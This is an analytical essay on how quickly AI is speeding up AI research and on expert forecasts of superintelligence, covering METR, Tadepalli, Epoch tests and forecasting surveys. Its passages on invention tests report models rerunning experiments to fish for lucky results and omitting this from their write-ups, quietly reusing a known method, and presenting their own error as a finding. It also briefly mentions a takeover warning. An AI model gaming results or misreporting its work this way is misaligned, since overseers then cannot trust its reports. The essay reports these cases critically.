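Tadepalli's main objection is to Cotra's second step. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used to train models, but not in the compute used for experiments. If AI makes researchers more productive, each chip they use for experiments becomes more valuable, so Anthropic would have a strong reason to give them more. He calls it "crazy" to think that Anthropic didn't give them more.

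Under Cotra's formula, extra experiment compute reduces the labour speed-up needed by the same factor. These figures leave out the allowance for ideas getting harder to find, which would raise them all:

| Speed of algorithmic progress | Experiment compute on trend | Twice the trend | Above trend by the same factor as labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times the old rate | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2.5 times | 6.3 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
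| 3 times | 9 | 4.5 | 3 |

Greenblatt's model, in which algorithmic progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, gives labour slightly more weight than Cotra's formula does. In this model, doubling experiment compute makes algorithms improve about 1.37 times as fast. Tadepalli reports that overall progress then speeds up by a factor of 1.24, even if AI helps researchers no more than before.

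In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50% if experiment compute grew in proportion to AI's help. As a rough explanation, the model's weights give labour 55% of the credit if labour and compute rose by the same factor, and 55% of the 80% that METR attributed to AI is 44%.

The argument is strong but has two weaknesses. Nobody has published how much compute Anthropic uses for experiments, so the claim that it bought extra chips is an inference from what a sensible company would do. And if Anthropic bought the chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI was still a cause of the progress that came from the chips, and METR could reasonably credit AI with that progress too.

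The division still matters for a forecast because the extra compute is partly a one-time gain. A company that uses a third of its chips for experiments can at most triple that share, and only if it stops training models and serving customers. After that, experiments can grow only as fast as the company's total compute. AI labour has no such limit, so a speed-up that came mostly from moving chips to research would be harder to repeat than one that came mostly from better AI researchers.

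Tadepalli also points to Google DeepMind, whose new Gemini models have caught up with the leaders on many benchmarks, although its research automation results look more like OpenAI's than those METR describes at Anthropic. If better internal models were decisive, DeepMind should have fallen further behind. He concedes that DeepMind may be behind on models that nobody outside the companies has seen.

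A three- to fivefold labour speed-up, roughly, seems more likely than a tenfold one, because experiment compute is unlikely to have stayed on trend. That would still be a very large effect for a technology that barely affected the pace of research two years ago.

### Testing whether AI can invent

Two recent tests suggest that AI isn't yet a good researcher by itself. One might expect it to be if it made researchers ten times faster at everything.

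Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one that humans had recently found. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours on a graphics chip and a strong existing method to beat (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Neither model had seen the paper on the human method or could use the internet.

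GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, apparently by copying older techniques. Its method also slowed training, and at equal running time the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5 produced no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up omitted its own reruns entirely. A person would have to check all such work, which reduces the time it saves.

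Newer models did better but still fell short, even though their training data probably included the human paper. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by rebuilding part of the human method without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several failed experiments. Since the models had probably seen the answer, their poor results suggest that they struggle to carry out difficult research ideas as well as to come up with them.

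Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the less well-defined job of answering the central questions of two unpublished papers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data have changed. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question, with $3,000 of model use and separate credits for experiments. The papers' authors then graded the results as they would a submission to a leading conference.

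They gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Their first ideas resembled the authors' own, but they dropped the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five hours. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the authors later found, but the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

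These results come from only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. But the failures weren't limited to one model. When Kirgis and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol one of the questions, it made nearly all the same mistakes. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) reports a similar weakness in agents that choose their own topics. The agents could repeatedly produce complete papers, but AI reviewers rated the papers' novelty low.

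### Strong engineering with weak invention

None of this contradicts METR, because a team can make faster progress even if AI never produces a good idea. Suppose a team used to test 50 ideas a year and one in 25 worked, which gave it two improvements. AI now writes the code, so the team tests 250. The extra ideas are worse, so only one in 50 works overall, but the team still finds five improvements, 2.5 times as many as before. The researcher who said that people used to skip experiments was describing this kind of gain. Running five times as many tests also requires five times as many chips unless the tests get smaller, which is another reason to take Tadepalli's argument seriously.

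AI development may also need less invention than academic papers do. Much of it involves improving a score that a computer can calculate, and agents have already beaten human experts at some such tasks. Kirgis and colleagues admit they don't know how much of the leading companies' progress depends on open-ended research.

But if AI speeds up only the engineering, the time spent on other work limits how much faster a researcher can be. Imagine that testing an idea takes ten hours of a researcher's time: one to think of it, eight to implement it and one to interpret the results. If AI cuts the eight hours to half an hour, the total falls to 2.5 hours and the researcher is four times as fast. Even if implementation took no time, the researcher would be only five times as fast. For a tenfold speed-up, AI would also have to help with coming up with ideas and interpreting results, unless those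 tasks took less than a tenth of the researcher's time to begin with.

If AI stays weak at invention, the acceleration should level off as human judgment becomes the slowest step, well before anyone builds a superhuman AI researcher. But if AI gets better at invention too, the present speed-up could be the start of a much larger one. The tests don't rule that out, because they covered models from the middle of the year and Anthropic's staff already have stronger ones. Owen and Bye think recent models score far better on their test than models from a year ago would have.

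### Measurements that would separate the explanations

The most useful missing number is how much compute Anthropic has used for experiments each month since early 2024. If that compute stayed on trend, Tadepalli's explanation fails and Cotra's estimate of 10 becomes much more plausible. If it rose to several times the trend, AI's direct contribution is probably modest. METR had planned to check a related figure, how compute was divided between capabilities and safety work, but Anthropic dropped the check midway through.

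Better evidence on labour would also help. A company could take its newest model away from randomly chosen teams for a few weeks and compare their progress with that of other teams. That would be expensive, and a few weeks may be too short to show whether AI leads to better research ideas. A cheaper option is to ask Anthropic's researchers what share of their compute they would give up to avoid losing AI entirely. Answers near 90% would support a sevenfold speed-up, and answers near 30% a speed-up of about 1.3 times.

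Benchmark scores over the next year will indicate whether the acceleration lasts, provided the benchmarks are new enough that models aren't already close to the maximum score. If Tadepalli's explanation is right, the pace of progress should slow once experiment compute can no longer grow faster than the company's total compute. If the pace keeps rising after that, AI labour is probably the reason.

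The best evidence about invention would come from repeating the two tests with newer models and human papers those models can't have seen. Epoch AI plans to repeat its test, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to try more papers with stronger models. If a model matched a new human method without help and reported its results honestly, that would remove the main reason to expect the need for human judgment to hold back the process.

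## Going from AI research to every other field

A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) could still be a mediocre lawyer, doctor or manager. A top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) has to beat the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks, and a superintelligence has to be even more capable. A forecast for either depends on when a SAR arrives and how long it then takes to get from AI research to every other field.

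Lifland and colleagues expect the step from a SAR to TED-AI to be short. They think a SAR will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, and they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%. Suppose a forecaster gives a 75% chance to a SAR by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance to TED-AI by the same date. That implies a two-in-three chance that, if a SAR arrives by then, AI will overtake the experts in nearly every other field within months.

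The biggest influence on their forecast was METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. Tadepalli objects that this finding only concerns AI research, so someone who already expected AI to stall before mastering other fields can accept all of METR's evidence without changing their mind. He finds it plausible that "fuzzy" tasks, which lack clear right answers, will hold AI back, but says he hasn't thought about it enough to take a side. His objection is correct, but METR's finding still affects the date of TED-AI, because an earlier SAR means the step to other fields starts earlier.

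The best-known model of this step, from the AI Futures Project, also leaves the question open. The project acknowledges that the model translates ability at AI research into general ability only very roughly. The model also assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms, which is much of what the two sides disagree about. In some of its simulations, a SAR leads to superintelligence within months, while in others the intelligence explosion stalls until more compute is available.

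### Why the step could be short

Learning methods tend to work in many fields. The same basic type of neural network, the transformer, handles text, images, sound and protein sequences. If a SAR found a way for AI to learn from far fewer examples, AI would improve in both law and medicine. Such a method should be possible, since a trainee doctor becomes competent after seeing a few thousand patients. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project considers data efficiency and continual learning (learning on the job) the two most plausible limitations of today's methods. Both are AI research problems, the kind a SAR would be good at solving.

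Scores on different benchmarks also tend to rise together. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* splits the Epoch Capabilities Index by subject. GPT-6 Astra scores a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167. The six-point gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores is modest on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart. But computer-graded benchmarks reveal little about tasks without clear right answers.

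The SAR itself would provide better evidence. By definition it has research taste, a kind of judgment people acquire slowly from ambiguous results. If developers managed to teach an AI research taste, they could probably teach it other kinds of judgment too.

### What AI research can't supply

AI research is unusually easy for an AI to learn. The code, the models and the records of past experiments are all on the company's own computers, and many experiments give a numerical result within days. A hospital's records are private, and a good ward manager knows much that isn't in any record and that a SAR couldn't work out by thinking harder.

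Running more copies of an AI only partly helps when results come slowly. If it takes two years to find out whether hiring a manager was a good decision, ten years allows only five rounds of deciding, seeing the result and adjusting. A million copies could learn from a million decisions in each round, but they would still get only five rounds.

Human experts, however, also get few chances to learn from results. An executive may hire only a few dozen senior managers in a career. An AI that had studied thousands of past hires might choose managers better than that executive, without waiting for new results, if companies were willing to share their records.

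### The evaluation problem

Training needs a signal that distinguishes better work from worse, and Genewein and colleagues call the lack of one the "Evaluation Problem". They want a measure of general intelligence that gives frequent feedback, takes few resources to scale up and still works when the AI is better than the people judging it, but nobody has one. They warn that without such a measure, self-improvement could stall or even make models worse.

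A simple calculation shows how much improvement is lost when the signal is weak. Suppose a model makes many attempts at a task, a judge picks the one it scores highest, and developers train the next model on that attempt. Suppose also that the quality of the attempts follows a bell curve. A perfect judge's pick from ten attempts is on average 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical attempt, and its pick from 100 is 2.5 better. If the judge's scores have a correlation of only 0.3 with true quality, its pick from 100 is 0.75 better. Even its pick from 10,000 is only about 1.2 better, which is less than a perfect judge gets from ten.

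The problem gets worse as the AI improves. A judge who is a competent manager can tell a bad business plan from a decent one, but may not be able to tell an excellent plan from a brilliant one. The correlation between the judge's scores and the plans' quality then falls towards zero, and the training stops helping. If the judge also prefers confident writing, more attempts will mostly make the writing more confident.

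One possible solution is to divide the judging into manageable parts. Someone who can't assess a 500-page plan might assess each of its claims with the help of AI assistants, and then use better assistants to judge harder plans. AI can also generate new tests. Genewein and colleagues think such methods would help increase the amount of feedback, but that making the tests general enough and keeping the process safe are still open problems.

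### Mathematics and office work in 2026

Mathematics has an excellent feedback signal, because proof checkers such as Lean can verify formal proofs. In 2026 AI proved that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations can break down in finite time. It also produced a proof in Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind the forces inside atomic nuclei. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the Lean version in November, while the 1,147-page written proof remained unreleased. Lean had already checked the steps, so people mainly had to confirm that the formal statement matched the problem as physicists understand it.

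Formal checking is also getting faster. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 built a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, as Linford (2026) reports in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust*. Andrew Wiles had already proved the theorem in the 1990s, but the new proof shows how quickly AI can turn a very long argument into something a computer can verify.

For an October study, Epoch AI gave six models 11 office tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders applied the same requirements they would to an employee, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

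*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains why 65% still counts as failure. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. Someone has to catch a mistake like that before the rest of the work is useful.

The November study tested newer models, and again none met the standard on any task. Hong found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two score roughly the same on Epoch's index. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a serious weakness in any model used as a judge.

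The result is a bit less damning than it sounds, because Epoch had already removed one task, making basic charts, that Fable 5.1 could usually do acceptably in one try. If a test drops tasks once AI masters them, its results won't reflect that progress.

Models are also improving quickly at other work that people have to judge. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI completes real freelance projects, such as architecture and video animation, as well as a paid professional did. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index launched. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a score of 15.8% for Fable 5, about twice Opus 4.8's 8.3%. A weak signal therefore seems to slow progress without stopping it, at least below the level of a good professional. Neither test shows what happens above that level, where people start to have trouble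 judging the work.

### A drug programme if thinking took no time

In some fields, results are clear but slow to arrive. A medical trial can show whether a drug works, but patients have to take it first. The table divides an imaginary 12-year drug programme into work that faster thinking could shorten and work that it couldn't. The figures are round and illustrative.

| Stage | Total years | Thinking and paperwork | Experiments and patients |
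|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target in the body | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Finding and improving a compound | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Safety tests in animals | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Phase 1 trial (safety in a few people) | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Phase 2 trial (first signs that it works) | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Phase 3 trial (many patients) | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Regulator's review | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 5 | 7 |

If thinking took no time, the programme would take seven years instead of 12, making it 1.7 times as fast. Thinking ten times as fast would already cut it to 7.5 years, so any further speedup would save at most another six months. The seven-year figure is itself optimistic, because it assumes that regulators would let AI do their whole review instantly.

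A superintelligence could also design better drugs, which would shorten trials. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs a quarter as many. If recruiting patients takes 1.5 of the 2.5 years in Phase 3, recruiting a quarter as many saves 1.1 years, and the whole programme becomes about twice as fast as today's. Choosing better drugs to test would also mean fewer failures. About one in ten drugs that enter trials reaches the market, and raising that to three in ten would triple the number of new drugs without speeding up any trial.

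Another shortcut is to find new uses for old drugs, and AI systems already propose candidates. An approved drug has already passed the early safety tests, so if thinking took no time, only the four years of Phase 2 and Phase 3 trials would remain.

AI is already helping with the early stages. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of proteins meant to attach to chosen targets, and specialised biology models helped fill in the details. A laboratory made 322 of these proteins, and 35 attached, according to Linford (2026), in *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab*. If each design has the same 11% chance of attaching, testing 20 gives a 90% chance that at least one will. That saves a lot of time in the second row of the table, but a protein that attaches to its target is still far from being a medicine. Robots that ran experiments day and night could also shorten the laboratory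 work. Halving the laboratory time in the first two rows would save nine months, but the human trials would take as long as before.

These delays limit what a superintelligence could achieve more than they postpone its arrival. To count as TED-AI, a system has to be better than the best drug researchers at their work, but it doesn't have to produce a medicine first. Those researchers learned from past trials, and an AI could study the records of far more trials than any of them. It would need new experiments mainly to learn what nobody knows yet.

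### When many AIs count as one superintelligence

A superintelligence might be an organisation of AIs. A research institute can solve problems that none of its members could solve alone, and Genewein and colleagues think a large group of human-level AIs could do the same on a much larger scale. Such a group could meet their threshold for ASI even if no individual AI were better than a person.

AIs would have some advantages as colleagues. In a human company, one manager can supervise perhaps ten people, so 20,000 workers need five layers of management, and information gets lost at each layer. If each manager were an AI that could supervise 150 workers at once, the company would need only two layers. Genewein and colleagues imagine an AI chief executive that talks to every employee directly.

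A group of 20,000 would still have trouble coordinating. It has about 200 million pairs of members, so they can't all consult one another about everything. A persuasive mistake can spread through the group, and a few faulty or hostile members can mislead the rest. Some steps also have to be done in order. If those steps make up 5% of a project, extra workers can never make it more than 20 times as fast.

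Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the copies are estimating a quantity, and half the variance in their errors comes from flaws they all share. Averaging a million estimates removes the other half but reduces the typical error by only 29%. Human groups benefit from members who know different things, whereas the members of today's AI groups often differ only in their instructions, and most of these groups' gains come from working in parallel. Genewein and colleagues leave open how much a group of near-identical models can outperform its individual members.

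Their bar requires an ASI to work about ten times as fast as human experts in virtually every field, but no amount of intelligence would make the imaginary drug programme more than about twice as fast. The bar therefore makes sense only if it applies to time spent thinking and excludes time spent waiting.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, that AI will change the world only as fast as people and institutions adopt it, however fast the technology advances. Genewein and colleagues summarise this view as saying that even AGI might have effects no larger than those of the internet or smartphones, and that societies would have time to adapt. The usual precedent is electric power. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners first had to redesign the buildings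 and the work.

Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, uses a definition of AGI that covers only intellectual tasks people do on a computer. He notes that this excludes most actual jobs, since it leaves out dealing with the physical world and with other people.

Hong and colleagues suggest that AI's economic effects may have been slow because its work isn't good enough yet, not because institutions are slow. An employer gets limited value from a report that meets 65% of the requirements, since someone has to find and fix the rest. Epoch partly automated its basic charts once a model could make them reliably. If models become reliable at many tasks at about the same time, adoption could speed up suddenly. But Epoch is a small organisation that studies AI, and a hospital would probably take longer.

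Genewein and colleagues add that competition will push companies to adopt AI as it gets cheaper. They think it highly plausible that today's cognitive work would become a cheap commodity even if the best models stopped improving.

The essay's argument is mainly about AI's effects, so it gives little reason to expect a SAR to take longer. AI companies adopt their own tools immediately and don't need anyone else to change. The argument is stronger for the next step, going from AI research to other fields. Much of the data about how hospitals, courts and factories work will come from using AI inside them, so if they adopt it slowly, AI will be slow to learn what their best people know.

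## Reading expert forecasts

Every forecast of superintelligence relies partly on judgement, because no equation shows how quickly hospitals will share what they know or whether AI will learn to assess a business plan. Experts' published forecasts range from next year to never. Some of that range reflects real disagreement, and some comes from differences in who answered and which event they had in mind.

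In the newest survey of AI researchers, more than half favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). The survey is more informative about attitudes than dates, because someone could favour a slowdown whether she expects superintelligence in 2030 or in 2080.

### A panel that expects AGI around 2050

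The newest large set of forecast dates is from April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, and from superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting world events. To meet its demanding definition of AGI, a system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

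The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. With that included, the chance of AGI is 20% by 2039 and roughly 40% (0.8 × 0.5) by 2050, and it doesn't reach 50% until about 2057.

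An earlier question described slow, moderate and rapid progress, and asked the same panel what percentage of panelists would pick each as the best description of 2030. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the Forecasting Research Institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a panelist who is certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 23% of the others to call it rapid. The institute has since corrected the wording in *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel.

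A single median also hides how much the experts disagree. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30%. AI produced major proofs this year on the Navier–Stokes equations and Yang–Mills theory, the subjects of two of those problems, so 30% already looks too cautious.

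### One survey, two answers 69 years apart

AI Impacts ran the best-known survey of AI researchers in autumn 2023 and published it in 2024. It asked some participants when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined answer was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. It asked others when machines would be able to do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply, and they gave a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

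These answers can't both be right, because an occupation consists of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can do every occupation too. Different people answered the two questions, so no respondent had to reconcile the two answers. The word "occupation" may make people think of customers, laws and habits, although both questions were only about what machines could do. The answers also changed a lot depending on whether respondents gave the year in which a milestone would become 50% likely or its probability by a given year.

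The way analysts combine the answers can change the forecast date. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each respondent gave only three pairs of years and probabilities, so analysts have to fit a curve to each set and then merge the curves. Both steps involve judgement. Suppose three researchers put the chance of some milestone by 2040 at 90%, 40% and 35%. Averaging their answers gives 55%, which puts the group's median date before 2040, but taking the middle answer gives 40%, which puts it after 2040.

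The forecast from the same question about tasks was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey, so the 2023 survey's forecast of 2047 was a large change. The 2023 survey is now three years old, and most of the evidence about AI that speeds up AI research is newer.

Few surveys have asked what would happen after human-level AI. In each AI Impacts survey since 2016, most respondents saw at least about an even chance that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of human-level AI. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which experts expected superintelligence within 30 years of human-level AI. Both results are too vague to give a date for superintelligence, but they show that many researchers took an intelligence explosion seriously long before current models existed.

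### Forecasting platforms

On Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter and revise forecasts at any time, opinion has moved faster than in the surveys. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports that the site's median date for the first general AI system moved from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025. The question counts only publicly announced systems, so it would miss one that a company kept for internal use. The AI Futures Project noted that by December 2025, a combined estimate from Metaculus and Manifold, a prediction market, gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030.

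People can update these forecasts whenever news arrives, so the forecasts go out of date less quickly than surveys do. But the participants are self-selected, and anyone who forecasts an event in the 2030s won't know for years whether they were right.

### How the AI Futures Project gets its dates

Unlike most surveys and platforms, the AI Futures Project publishes detailed reasoning for its dates. Its model first estimates when AI will be an automated coder, meaning that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It then estimates how long AI will take to match the best human researchers' taste in choosing experiments, which makes it a SAR. Finally, it simulates how quickly a SAR improves itself into a TED-AI and then an ASI. Many of the inputs are guesses, so the group runs the model many times with different values and reports the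 spread of dates.

To date the automated coder, the model originally extended METR's time horizons. But nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would have, so in August the group added methods based on AI companies' revenue and on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, give a simple version of the uplift method. It assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially, since an uplift of one means no help at all. The waiting time is:

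D × log₂((U₂ − 1) / (U₁ − 1))

U₁ is the uplift now, U₂ is the uplift an automated coder would provide, and D is the time uplift minus one takes to double. Kokotajlo estimated these at 2, 20 and five months. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. If AI made coding only 1.2 times as fast in August, the date would be a year later. The full model gives earlier dates because it also includes AI speeding up its own improvement.

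Each forecaster then adjusts the model's dates by hand. In December 2025, for example, Lifland moved the date for the automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data.

### Why its dates kept moving

The group's dates moved later in 2025 and earlier in 2026:

| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
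|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion in 2028 | Superhuman coder in 2030 | First published forecast |
| December 2025 | Automated coder in late 2029 | Automated coder in 2032 | A new model in which partly automated research speeds up progress less |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Time horizons were doubling faster |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods and better evidence |
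| November 2026 | SAR likely in 2027 | SAR likely in 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

A superhuman coder is slightly more capable than an automated coder, so the first row isn't fully comparable with the next ones. The December delay had more to do with changes to the model than with disappointing AI. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shortened the estimates of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, also cut his estimate of the horizon an automated coder would need, at 80% success, from three years to one.

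The medians don't show how widely the forecasters disagree about how long it could take. In August, Kokotajlo's 10% and 90% dates for the automated coder were January 2027 and April 2030. Lifland, using the same model, gave June 2027 and October 2070. In the same update, the group agreed to forecast what would happen if AI developers went as fast as technically possible. Until then, its members hadn't agreed on whether to allow for governments slowing development.

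Lifland and colleagues made their November forecast in response to METR's assessment of Anthropic, which they took to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. When the group kept only the simulations that matched the new figure, the median date for a SAR was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The group combined these results with their judgement to forecast a probable SAR in 2027 and a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 without a deliberate slowdown.

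The February date deserves less weight than the overall forecast. A result that was very unlikely under the model may mean that progress is unusually fast, but it may also mean that the model is wrong or that the 1.7 is too high. Discarding over 96% of the simulations accounts only for the first possibility. If extra chips for experiments explain much of Anthropic's acceleration, as Tadepalli suspects, the group has matched its model to the wrong number.

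### The most likely year is not the median

Many readers first heard of the group through *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over its own development that year. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that when the scenario came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the intelligence explosion was already 2028. The scenario stayed in 2027 because he still thought that was the single most likely year.

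A forecaster's median year can be years later than her modal year, the single most likely one. Suppose she gives a 20% chance that superintelligence arrives in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029, 8% in 2030 and smaller amounts in every year after that. Her modal year is 2027, but the total doesn't pass 50% until 2030, and she thinks there is an 80% chance that superintelligence won't arrive in 2027. Someone who reports 2027 as her prediction may later accuse her of pushing it back when she publishes her median. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from January 2026, explained the difference after several newspapers misread the group's forecasts.

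### What individuals expected in late 2026

In November, METR's assessment led several prominent people to predict earlier dates. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host who interviews leading AI researchers, now expects superintelligence by 2030. In 2025, Patel stressed that models couldn't learn on the job as people do, and thought that a model that could might quickly become superintelligent.

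Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training AI with human feedback, warned that AI systems could take over within six to 12 months. He said only that a takeover was possible that soon. His warning is also not a forecast of superintelligence, since either event might happen without the other.

Mowshowitz puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. If nobody slows development, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks some people are overreacting to METR's report, and that many of them should have changed their minds months earlier.

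The heads of AI companies have mostly predicted earlier dates than outside experts. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses the term to mean AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* made this prediction more precise and gave it about a 6% chance, though this estimate predates METR's assessment.

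Others expect a much longer wait. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025) recounts that in October 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said fully capable agents would take about a decade. When Patel asked him what the bottleneck was, he answered, "Actually making it work". In the institute's median expert forecast, if AGI comes this century, there is a 25% chance that it arrives after 2065, and Landgrebe and Smith think no machine will ever achieve it.

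The forecasts compare as follows:

| Who answered | Event | Method | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers, 2023 (AI Impacts) | Machines can do every task | Survey | 50% by 2047 |
| Researchers, 2023 (AI Impacts) | Machines can do every occupation | Survey | 50% by 2116 |
| Experts, spring 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | Most panelists agree AGI exists | Repeated panel | 80% before 2100, with a median of 2050 if it happens |
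| Metaculus users, June 2025 | A public general AI system | Open platform | Median of 2033 |
| Modellers, November 2026 (Lifland and colleagues) | TED-AI, without a deliberate slowdown | Models and judgement | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Patel, November 2026 | Superintelligence | Judgement | By 2030 |

### Making two forecasts comparable

The forecasts of the institute's panel and the AI Futures Project seem to be more than 20 years apart. A proper comparison requires both groups to estimate the probability of the same event by the same date. For example, both could estimate the chance that, by the end of 2027, a system meets the institute's definition of AGI and most of the institute's panel agrees that it does.

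The panel gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 if AGI arrives this century. Estimating the chance before 2028 requires an assumption about how that 25% is spread over the years. If it is spread evenly from mid-2026 to the end of 2039, about 3% falls before 2028. Multiplying by the 80% chance that AGI arrives at all gives roughly 2%.

The AI Futures Project's range has a midpoint of 50%, but it applies to TED-AI and assumes no deliberate slowdown. The remaining figures are made up, and each is the chance of one further condition if the earlier ones hold:

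| Extra assumption | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| TED-AI before 2028, without a slowdown | 50% | 50% |
| Nobody slows development enough to prevent it | 80% | 40% |
| A company sells it before 2028 | 50% | 20% |
| It costs no more than five times as much as human labour | 80% | 16% |
| Most of the panel already agrees that it is AGI | 75% | 12% |

The gap is now between 12% and 2%. A system could also meet the panel's definition without being a TED-AI, because it only has to beat the 90th percentile of professionals rather than the top experts. That would raise the 12% a little.

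A sixfold difference is still a serious disagreement, though some of it may be because the panel answered six months before METR's report. But much of the original gap came from conditions that have little to do with how capable AI will be. Estimating when superintelligence could exist means removing the conditions about sales and agreement from the panel's forecast, which would move its dates earlier. The AI Futures forecast would need to include the chance of a slowdown to estimate when superintelligence will exist, and that would move its dates later.

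### Who answers, and what they might gain

The choice of respondents can move a median by more than a decade. In the 2012–13 survey, people at a conference on AGI gave a median of 2040 for human-level AI, while members of the Greek AI association gave 2050. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a survey median of 2030 for AI that beats humans at every cognitive task, 17 years earlier than the AI Impacts figure for a similar milestone. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, ran that survey in 2025, and the people who chose to take it probably already expected fast progress.

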